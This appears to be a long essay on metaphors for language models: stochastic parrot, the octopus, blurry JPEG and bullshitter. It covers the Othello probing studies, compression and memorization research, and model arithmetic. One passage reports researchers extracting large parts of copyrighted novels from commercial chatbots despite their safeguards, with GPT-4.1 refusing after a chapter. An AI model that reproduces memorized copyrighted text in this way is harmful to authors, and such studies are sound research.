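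Gary Marcus (2026) thinks people have misread the Riemann result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, he calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but points out that Claude didn't do it alone. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have managed without such guidance. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Few other fields have anything like that, and in most of them nobody can check an answer mechanically. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't generalize to much else.

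Marcus is right that the achievement belongs to a mathematician, a model and a proof checker together. Alpöge, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), gives Claude a large share of the credit and says that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". It is hard for outsiders to judge how large that share was. But Alpöge's guidance doesn't show that Claude was merely repeating text, because Alpöge could not have led it to recite a proof that neither of them had. The checker didn't supply the proof either, since it only accepts or rejects what it receives.

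Marcus's point about other fields is stronger, and it concerns how far the ability extends rather than whether the output is new. Two days after the proof's release, when hardly anyone could have examined it, he also wrote that no new techniques had come out of it as far as he had heard.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object for a different reason. They argue that a proof is special because it lets mathematicians see for themselves that a theorem is true, which requires that people can understand the proof and share its ideas. A machine can check a formal proof in Lean without anyone understanding it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) similarly distinguish a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, meaning how well it serves the various purposes that proofs have for mathematicians.

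The objection was factually fair in November. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that Alpöge published no paper in ordinary language. Alpöge had said such a paper would be over 250,000 pages long, a figure that Marcus repeats. Alpöge later said that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

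Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a new version on 25 November that was only about 76,000 lines long and passed all the checks. Rubinstein was also writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. On 22 November it was 265 pages long and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

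De Toffoli and Duede worry about what people understand, whereas the parrot image describes what the model does. Even if their objection is entirely right, Claude's contribution would still not be repetition.

The proof is weaker evidence about meaning than it seems. Lean checks whether a proof's symbols follow the rules of inference, regardless of what they stand for. A formal proof is one of the few kinds of writing that can succeed on form alone, so someone who thinks language models have only form can accept this one without changing their mind.

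### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued for that view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, a year before the parrot paper. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between such an expression and what a speaker wants to convey with it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system given only expressions has no way to learn this relation. They illustrate this with a story.

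Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. After a while it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A says, and it notices that some words turn up in similar contexts. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

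At first this goes well, because most of the messages are small talk and the octopus can produce new sentences of the kind B used to send. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it worked. The octopus can't build one, since it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It has seen B praise A's earlier projects, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning of the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on how to make a weapon. The old messages contain nothing similar, and the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

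The story makes two points, which have held up differently. One is a prediction that a system trained on form will fail when a new situation demands knowledge of the world. Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear message on GPT-2 and got useless replies. A current assistant will give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and will also discuss how to design a coconut catapult. The octopus had only two people's small talk to learn from, while a language model is trained on survival manuals, physics textbooks and many stories about bears. If a defender replies that the answers were already in the training text, then the octopus failed because it had too little text to learn from, and its failure is not evidence about the limits of form in general.

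The other point is that even if the octopus always replied sensibly, it wouldn't know what "coconut" refers to and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects. Good answers alone can't refute this, because the argument is that a system could give them without knowing what they are about. Researchers have to look inside such a system to find out whether it has learned anything about the things the text describes.

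### The Othello experiments

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a board game in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs change color. A game can be written as a list of squares, such as "D3, C5, F6".

The researchers trained a small network, built like a GPT model, to predict the next move from 20 million such lists, which a program had made by choosing legal moves at random. The network never saw a board and nobody gave it the rules. To the network, "D3" was just one of 60 arbitrary tokens. (Nobody ever plays on the four central squares, which have discs from the start.)

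The network learned to play by the rules, and its top choice was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. To find out whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another network with one of the four possible opening moves left out of the training games, then tested it on games that began with that move. The error rate was 0.02 percent.

Next they looked for a representation of the board inside the game network. They trained a **probe**, a small separate network that predicts from the game network's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. It got about 1.7 percent of the squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

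A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the last test is the most important one. In the middle of a game, the researchers altered the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite color, but they didn't change the list of moves. If the network used its internal board, its predictions should now fit the altered board, and they did. In 500 test positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors by the rules of the altered board, compared with 2.68 when the activity wasn't altered. Another 500 positions used altered boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have copied its moves for them from any game. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

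Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe, which left some suspicion that the probe was computing part of the board state itself. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe is enough if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

So a network can learn from form alone about what produced it. This contradicts the idea that such a system can only learn which tokens follow which. Critics dispute how much it shows beyond that.

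Some doubt that the network has a real model of the game. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two others analyzed a similar network and described a large collection of narrow rules, for instance that B4 is empty if A4 has appeared in the list and B4 has not. Together, these rules nearly always give the right board, but none of them resembles the short rule a person learns in a minute. This is a fair description of how the network works out the board, but it doesn't show that the network has no representation of the board.

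Others question whether good predictions imply an accurate model in messier cases. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the map of Manhattan that the researchers reconstructed from them contained streets that don't exist, some running over others. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the real streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

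Othello is also an unusually favorable case, because the list of moves determines the position of every disc, while no amount of text determines the state of the world. Even in Othello, the network learns how the squares relate to one another but cannot learn from the lists whether A1 is at the top left or the bottom right of a real board, or that a disc is an object one can hold. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus might likewise work out that coconuts grow on palms and float, and still not recognize one.

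I think a narrower version of their argument still holds. They have to concede that learning from form gives a system structure as well as form, but they can still say that it doesn't link that structure to the objects themselves.

### Language as something people do

Some critics think adding that link would not be enough. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) reject the assumption that a language is a complete thing that text can capture. They draw on enactivism, a school of cognitive science, and treat language as an activity that requires a body, other people to act with, and something at stake. Speakers can go hungry, lose a job or get hurt, and they speak partly to manage such risks. When a job applicant chooses an answer, all of this is involved, but the transcript records only the words. Birhane and McGann conclude that language models in their present form can't be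 linguistic agents in the way people are, because the models have no body and nothing to lose.

They write that we can learn nothing important about human language from a language model, just as we can learn nothing important about how hummingbirds fly from an Airbus. The comparison supports them on that point. But an Airbus does fly, and it carries passengers. Knowing that a language model works differently from a person is likewise of little use to someone who wants to know what the model can do.

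I accept most of what Birhane and McGann say about people. On their account, no test of a model's answers could count against the claim about meaning. That makes the claim very secure, but it also means the claim implies little about which tasks a model will fail at. Much of the parrot image's influence comes from the suggestion that the claim does predict such failures.

### Whether the image fits reasoning models

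In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but no longer does. They base this on reasoning models such as o1, which can try an approach, detect a mistake in their own text and try another. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model gets new information from its own output. Kempt and Lavie also cite a theoretical result that writing out steps lets a model solve problems that the same kind of model can't solve in a single step. This makes sense because the model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so more tokens allow more calculation.

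They call the process simulated reasoning, because the model learned it partly by imitating how people think aloud. Kempt and Lavie hold that this is a genuine part of reasoning, because reasoning can be something one does without grasping why it works. A schoolchild who carries the one in an addition has often never understood place value, and still gets the right sum. They also object that the image puts models and parrots together in one class of things that don't speak as humans do, as if being different meant being worse. (They worry about its effect on the demand for regulation as well.)

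They think these models still lack understanding, common sense and any grounding in the world, and that this makes the models' reasoning brittle. So they dispute the claim about repetition but largely accept the claim about meaning.

Answering doesn't change a model's parameters, so when Kempt and Lavie say that a model learns from its own output, the benefit lasts only until the conversation ends. They also mention an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written steps on some tasks. If so, the visible steps don't always contain the computation that produces the answer, and reading them as a record of the model's reasoning can be a mistake.

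Bender's criticism of language models has not softened. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedic survey of the idea of AI, classes them among "synthetic media generating machines", along with programs that make pictures and video. Bender argues that the label "AI" lumps together unrelated programs, such as those for chess, translation and protein structure, and so creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. One of the survey's themes is people's tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is there, called the Eliza effect after a 1960s chatbot.

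The best defense of the parrot image combines this effect with the octopus story. People can't help making sense of fluent language, and they supply whatever is missing, as A did with "Cool idea, great job!" Even a strong impression that a chatbot understands is therefore poor evidence that it does, and better models only strengthen the impression. This seems right to me for conversation, where the person judging the answer also interprets it.

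The argument is much less convincing where nobody has to interpret the output. Charitable reading can't help a proof get through a proof checker or a program pass a test. The complaint about lumping different systems together is also weaker now. Programs that calculate protein structures are separate from chatbots, but a single language model now translates, writes software and helps to prove theorems.

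The claim about meaning also depended on models learning from form alone, which fewer models now do. Bender and Koller allowed in 2020 that a system might learn some meaning if its training included more than form. Many current models train on pictures as well as text, and some train on tasks where a program they write has to run. When a user names a file and an agent deletes it, the name is connected to that particular file, at least by cause and effect. The octopus's words had no such connection to coconuts. Birhane and McGann would still not count this as meaning, because the agent has nothing to lose if it deletes the wrong file.

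## The blurry JPEG: a model as lossy compression of its training text

In 2013 a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house and found that the copy gave the wrong areas for some rooms. The original listed three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy listed all three as 14.13. The Xerox machine scanned each page and compressed the image before printing it. To save space, its software stored only one of any set of similar patches and printed it in place of the others, and it had treated the three area labels as similar.

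The incorrect numbers were perfectly legible, so readers had no visible sign of the error. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) used the incident to explain why chatbots make false statements so fluently.

Compression is **lossless** if you can recover the original exactly, as with a zip file, and **lossy** if some detail is permanently lost, as with a JPEG photograph or an MP3 recording. People normally compress text losslessly, because one wrong character can ruin a computer program. Chiang asks the reader to imagine losing the internet forever and having a server with only 1 percent of the space needed for a copy of the web. A lossless copy wouldn't fit. But a program could record statistical regularities in the text, discard the wording and answer questions with the gist of what it had kept, and Chiang argues that ChatGPT is much like such a program.

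On this view, hallucinations are compression artifacts, like the three rooms of 14.13 square meters. A program that has thrown away 99 percent of the original must fill in the gaps, and what it adds will look plausible. Chiang compares this to how image software estimates a missing pixel from its neighbors. ChatGPT does something similar when asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, producing text that falls somewhere between the two.

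Chiang thought the rephrasing also makes a chatbot seem more intelligent than it is. A program that answered every question with an exact quotation would look like a slightly better search engine. A chatbot that can't quote has to paraphrase, and teachers take paraphrase as a sign that a student has understood.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

The link between language models and compression is exact. A program can store a token in −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability a model gave that token. If the model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, they take 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, or 7 in total. Without a model, if 50,000 tokens were equally likely each time, each token would take about 15.6 bits and the sentence about 62.

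Arithmetic coding achieves this. The program starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the half that belongs to the actual first token, divides that half among the possible second tokens, keeps the quarter of it that belongs to the actual second token, and so on. After four tokens the range is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/128 of its original width. Identifying one of 128 equal parts takes 7 bits, because 2⁷ is 128, and the overhead is at most a bit or two. To recover the sentence, a second program runs the same model, divides the range in the same way and uses the bits to identify each token.

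The training loss is the same quantity in different units, because it uses −ln *p* instead of −log₂ *p*. Dividing the loss by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. The phone message "am at the station", with penalties that add up to 1.27, would take about 1.8 bits. Lowering a model's loss on a text therefore shortens the code for that text by the same proportion. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the idea back to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948.

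Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this out with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech, and compared the results with ordinary compression programs. The figures give the compressed size as a share of the original:

| Program | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
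|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general use) | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla on images and speech, 43.4 and 16.4 percent.)

Chinchilla was trained almost entirely on text, yet it compressed images and sound better than formats engineers designed for them. A stored copy of the web wouldn't help compress a voice recording. Chinchilla could compress one because it picks up regularities in whatever is in its context, including kinds of data absent from its training data. Small models don't have this ability. A network with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, shrank Wikipedia to 17 percent of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images.

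The table leaves out the size of the model, though restoring the files also requires the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed Wikipedia text together are about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte. Delétang and colleagues estimate that such a model saves space overall only when it compresses terabytes of data.

This compression is lossless, whereas a JPEG is lossy. A program that has both the model and the 7 bits can restore the sentence exactly. A chatbot has the model but not the bits, and its sampling software makes random choices in their place. This produces the kind of sentence the model predicts, but usually not one from the training text.

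### Frozen concentrate

A week after Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compared language models to frozen orange juice concentrate instead, in Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). A factory removes the water from the juice, and the customer adds water back at home. Fortnow treats everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. In his comparison, training removes the randomness, and the chatbot adds new randomness when it writes.

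A JPEG program tries to recreate one particular picture. There are many good ways to write an encyclopedia article about a given subject, and a chatbot only has to produce one of them. Fortnow expresses this with Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints a text *x*. One can split the description of *x* into a program *p* that describes a whole set of suitable texts, and a number that picks *x* out of the set. If the set has *m* members, then

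|*p*| + log₂ *m* ≈ *K*(*x*)

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. The program is the concentrate and the number is the water. If a subject allowed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ good articles, choosing one would take 1,000 bits, and a chatbot could get those by tossing coins. No general method can find the best *p*, so Fortnow expects even good models to make some mistakes.

A commenter objected that Chiang's comparison survives if the "original picture" means the knowledge in the training text rather than its wording. This objection points to a weakness in Fortnow's image. An article's wording and paragraph order can be replaced, like the water in his juice, but the date of a treaty can't. During pretraining, a date is just another token that is hard to predict, and a model that replaces it with a random likely date has lost some of the text's knowledge.

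### Why discarding detail helps a model learn

Chiang treats the lost detail as a defect. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) agrees that a language model is best seen as lossy compression, but argues that losing detail is how the model learns. The paper examines how a model's internal activity compresses the text the model is reading, whereas Chiang describes how the parameters compress the training text.

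They start from rate-distortion theory, another of Shannon's ideas. The rate is the amount of information a compressed version keeps, and the distortion is the resulting error. A compressor's purpose determines what it can safely drop. MP3s leave out frequencies that people mostly can't hear, and JPEGs leave out slight variations of color that people mostly can't see. A language model is pretrained to predict what comes next, so it can drop anything that doesn't help with that.

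A version called the information bottleneck makes this precise. Let *X* be the text so far, *Y* the text that follows and *Z* the model's internal representation of *X*. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the number of bits that *Z* reveals about *X*. The best representation is the one that makes this as small as possible:

*I*(*X*;*Z*) − β × *I*(*Y*;*Z*)

The first term penalizes the model for all the information it keeps, and the second rewards it for keeping information that helps predict *Y*. The number β sets the weight of the second term. When β is zero, the best strategy is to discard everything, and when β is very high, it is to keep every detail that helps at all to predict *Y*.

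"The capital of Kazakhstan is" and "Kazakhstan's capital city is" have nearly the same continuations. If a model's representation drops the difference between them, what the model learns about one phrase also applies to the other, so discarding detail can produce generalization. The phone's table doesn't carry over what it learns in this way. The photocopier also merged things that looked alike, but it merged three numbers whose differences mattered.

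Conklin and colleagues tracked these quantities through the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions. Early in training, the model's representations gained information about the text that follows. Around the time the loss leveled off, the representations began to lose information about the input while keeping most of what helped with prediction. This second phase took up most of pretraining. A 32-billion-parameter version went through the same two phases. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but never compressed much in the second.

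They also compared information measures for 47 finished open models with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. Predictive information alone, *I*(*Y*;*Z*), had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08). The ratio *I*(*Y*;*Z*) / *I*(*X*;*Z*), which is higher when less of the information a model keeps is useless for prediction, had a correlation of 0.52. The best predictor, at 0.76, was how much information a model's representations contain about which of two answers people prefer. Post-training can increase this preference information while hardly changing how much of the input a model keeps, so Conklin and colleagues suggest that pretraining does the broad compression and post-training changes which information is kept.

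These correlations don't show that better compression caused the higher scores. Earlier research on smaller networks found that some generalize without any compression phase. The measurements are also rough, because nobody can compute the true information content of representations this large. Conklin and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 samples of web text, using no more than a few tokens of context at a time. Their estimate is good enough to compare models on the same samples, but it is weaker support for the paper's claim that the compression is close to optimal.

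### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much text a model's parameters can store. Ordinary text is unsuitable because a model can predict much of it without having stored it. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly may have memorized the number or calculated it. So they trained small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Nothing in one string helps to predict another, so any improvement in prediction must come from storage.

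As the researchers added strings, each model stored more of them until it reached a limit. This limit was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits added no storage for strings.

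This figure allows a rough calculation for larger models, on the assumptions that it holds at their size and that a token averages four bytes of text:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 8 billion |
| Storage at 3.6 bits per parameter | 79 gigabytes | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Training text | 499 billion tokens, or 2 terabytes | 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes |
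| Storage per training token | 1.3 bits | 0.002 bits |
| Ratio of text to storage | 25 to 1 | 17,000 to 1 |

Chiang's ratio of a hundred to one was a sensible guess for the models of the time. If all text compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Chinchilla, GPT-3 would have had room for nearly half of its training collection, and Llama 3 8B for less than a thousandth of its own. Llama 3 8B still does better than GPT-3 on standard tests, so a blurrier copy can evidently be a more capable model.

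Other methods give different estimates of capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier studies, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 with a different setup. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could hold only a tiny part of its training data.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text instead of random strings. The models first memorized individual passages. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less of each passage and began to predict unseen text better. One explanation is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what they have in common. This fits Conklin and colleagues' account, although the two groups measured different things.

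### Books that come out sharp

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, even though an average of 0.002 bits per token suggests that a model contains no exact passage of any length. Chiang had also ruled this out, writing that anyone looking for an exact sequence would only ever get an approximation.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies used for training. They took 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that a model would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1 percent.

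That threshold is strict, because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 percent would produce all 50 only 0.5 percent of the time. As a check, the researchers ran the test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold.

The results for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, show how uneven the storage is:

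| Text | Share memorized |
|---|---|
| Random passages from Books3 | 0.6% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96% |
| *1984* | effectively all |

Most of the 200 books were under 2 percent. But the model had stored the Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that it regenerated the entire book from its first few words, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting.

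Commercial chatbots have also memorized some such texts, despite safeguards against reciting them. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books published before the models' training from four commercial models. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 percent of one Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The longest unbroken passage, from Gemini, was 9,070 words long. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training.

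Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They are also minimums. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have stored more of the book than the researchers recovered.

GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* looks much more like what Chiang described. Ahmed and colleagues found no memorized passage in it, but the scene, the characters and the mood were right. The novel has a gaunt figure with "flesh pale as milk", and GPT-4.1 wrote of one with "armor pale as bone".

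A JPEG program divides a picture into small squares and rounds off the detail in all of them by the same rules, so the loss is spread fairly evenly. A language model's loss is less even, because it keeps a few passages of its training text word for word and only a rough version of most. It has enough room to store those passages exactly. At the compression rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, an 80,000-word novel would take up less than 40 kilobytes. Llama 3.1 70B, with about 31 gigabytes of storage, could hold several hundred thousand such novels if it held nothing else.

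Repetition probably explains much of the pattern. Storing a passage that occurs once in the training text saves about as many bits as it costs. If people have copied and quoted the passage a thousand times, storing it costs the same but lowers the loss a thousand times over. Even in books that the models had barely memorized, Cooper and colleagues found that several companies' models knew the same famous lines, which are all over the web. But the developers' choices matter as well. DeepSeek and Alibaba models of about the same size as Llama had memorized only 4 to 6 percent of *The Alchemist*. (Courts are now considering whether a model that contains a book in this way is itself a copy of it.)

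By the same reasoning, compression should cause more false statements about facts that are rare in the training text. A model should retain a fact that appears in thousands of documents, but if a minor politician's birthplace is mentioned only twice, the model is likely to give some other plausible town. Hallucinations also have other causes, including the way developers train and grade a chatbot's answers.

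### Arithmetic as a test of understanding

Chiang took seriously the argument that compression can lead to understanding. Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for the tightest lossless compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, because he believes that the best way to compress text is to understand it. (Zip reduces the gigabyte to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115.) Chiang gives the example of a file containing a million sums. The shortest way to store it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and save a calculator program, which can then do any other sum as well.

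So Chiang checked whether GPT-3 had found those rules. It almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, but it was right only 10 percent of the time with five-digit numbers, and its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1. It couldn't have memorized its correct answers, since few web pages contain a sum like "245 + 821". Chiang concluded that it had learned a superficial approximation of arithmetic, and suspected that its knowledge of economics was no deeper.

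Later models do much better but still fail the test in its strict form. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers and write only the answer. They set 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model's accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits.

The mistakes differ from GPT-3's, however. In most of them, the model either shifted one number sideways, as if it had lined up the columns wrongly, or made a carrying error where a column added up to 9 or 10. These two errors account for 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits each.

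Direct evidence also shows that models carry digits when they add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of a model adding three-digit numbers. From the nineteenth layer on, the probes detected with almost perfect accuracy whether each column produced a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes most wrong digits to an error in this internal carry.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found something similar with multiplication. In *Close enough?*, they gave nearly 17,000 problems to small models. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, gave a wrong answer, it was off by only 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, it still gave an odd digit for an odd one or an even digit for an even one 93 percent of the time, against about 44 percent by chance. Small models from Google and Meta didn't show this pattern. But errors like Qwen's are hard to explain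 as faulty recall of a multiplication table. They look like the output of several rough calculations, including one for the size of the answer and another for whether a digit is odd or even.

Models multiply much more accurately when they write out their working. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14 percent of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 98 percent with full reasoning. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the leading models still can't do five-digit multiplication without writing out any steps.

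Running code nearly solves the problem. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python script, and it made errors only when it skipped the script or copied the result wrongly. This is close to what Chiang described as the best way to compress a file of sums, which is to replace the list of answers with a calculator. A model that can write such a script has the principles of arithmetic in a usable form, even if it applies them unreliably without a script. GPT-3 did fail at arithmetic, but its failure was a poor guide to what a larger model with better training could learn from compressing the web.

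### Training on a model's own output

Chiang also suggested judging a model by whether its developer would train the next one on its output. A JPEG loses more detail each time someone saves it again, like a photocopy of a photocopy, and Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep ChatGPT's writing out of the training text for GPT-4. He wrote that the analogy would no longer apply if models ever produced output as good as their input, but he suspected that this would take a major breakthrough.

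Researchers have since confirmed the danger, which they call **model collapse**. Suppose that 1 percent of the articles about a city mention its old name. A model writes 100 new articles, each with a 1 percent chance of mentioning it, and its successor learns only from those. The chance that none of the 100 contains the old name is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, neither the successor nor any model trained only on its output can learn the name. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, quoted in *Context Collapse* (2026), call the results "irreversible defects". *SynthSentry* (2026) describes how repeated training of this sort opens a gap between language models' fluency and their factual accuracy, much like the photocopier that produced clear type but wrong numbers.

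Researchers disagree about how much machine-written text it takes to do harm. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that collapse is unavoidable if each generation learns only from the previous one's output. Keeping even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and a reply that many of the worst scenarios assume unrealistic training.

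These results conflict less than they seem to. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that researchers use "model collapse" differently. Some mean that a model gets worse with every generation until it is useless, while others mean only that it does worse than it would have with the same amount of human writing. A little human writing in the training data can prevent the first without preventing the second. The usual remedy, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep plenty of it there.

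Developers have started to train models on text generated by models, which Chiang thought they would avoid. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes synthetic data as a common way to meet the growing demand for training text, and *The Deterministic Horizon* says that leading models train more and more on their own outputs. Developers also routinely train small "student" models on the answers of a larger "teacher". By Chiang's criterion, this should raise our opinion of the output, but a company may also use synthetic text because it is running out of human text.

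A better reason to think the comparison fails here is that developers can select which outputs they train the next model on. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is one way to do this. If 5 out of 100 attempted programs work, developers can use tests to identify those 5, which adds information that was not in the old model's output. Saving a JPEG again adds no such information. A model trained this way can become better than the one that wrote its examples.

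Most writing has no such check. If a chatbot writes a web page about a minor historical figure from memory, and a later model uses that page as a source, the page passes its errors on. Chiang expected the web to become "a blurrier version of itself" in this way, and he may well be right about pages like that.

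## The bullshitter: whether models are indifferent to truth

According to the blurry JPEG comparison, a chatbot makes some false statements because the model has lost information. Calling a chatbot a bullshitter is a more serious charge, because it implies that the truth would make no difference to its answers even if the model had the right information.

The charge rests on the distinction between lying and bullshitting that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew in "On Bullshit", a 1986 essay republished as a short book in 2005. Suppose a man tells the police that his brother was at home on Friday night, knowing that his brother was out. He has to keep track of where his brother was, or he might tell the truth by accident. A liar therefore pays as much attention to the facts as an honest witness does, though for the opposite purpose. A student who talks confidently in a seminar without having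 done the reading is bullshitting. She wants to seem well read, and although some of her remarks may be true, she would have made them even if they were false.

The liar and the bullshitter both mislead their listeners, but about different things. In a passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the liar hides an attempt to lead us away from the truth, while the bullshitter hides that the truth of his statements is "of no central interest to him". Frankfurt thought the bullshitter did more harm. In lines quoted by the education researcher Punya Mishra, he wrote that the liar at least opposes the truth, whereas the bullshitter "pays no attention to it at all".

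### The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater

Plenty of people had called ChatGPT a bullshitter before June 2024, when Hicks, Humphries and Slater published "ChatGPT is bullshit" in a philosophy journal. Theirs is the version that people argue about. Times Higher Education reported within weeks that the paper had had more than 400,000 readings. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
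2. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to produce text that reads like a person's, and nothing in that design aims at truth.
3. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say true things. If it has any, they come from its design, so they aim at sounding human.
4. Either way ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, so everything it writes is bullshit, including the true sentences.

They then split bullshit into two kinds. **Hard bullshit** is meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as when the student wants to pass for someone who has read the book. **Soft bullshit** lacks that intention. It comes, for example, from someone who talks just for the sake of talking, with no thought for the truth or for the impression it makes.

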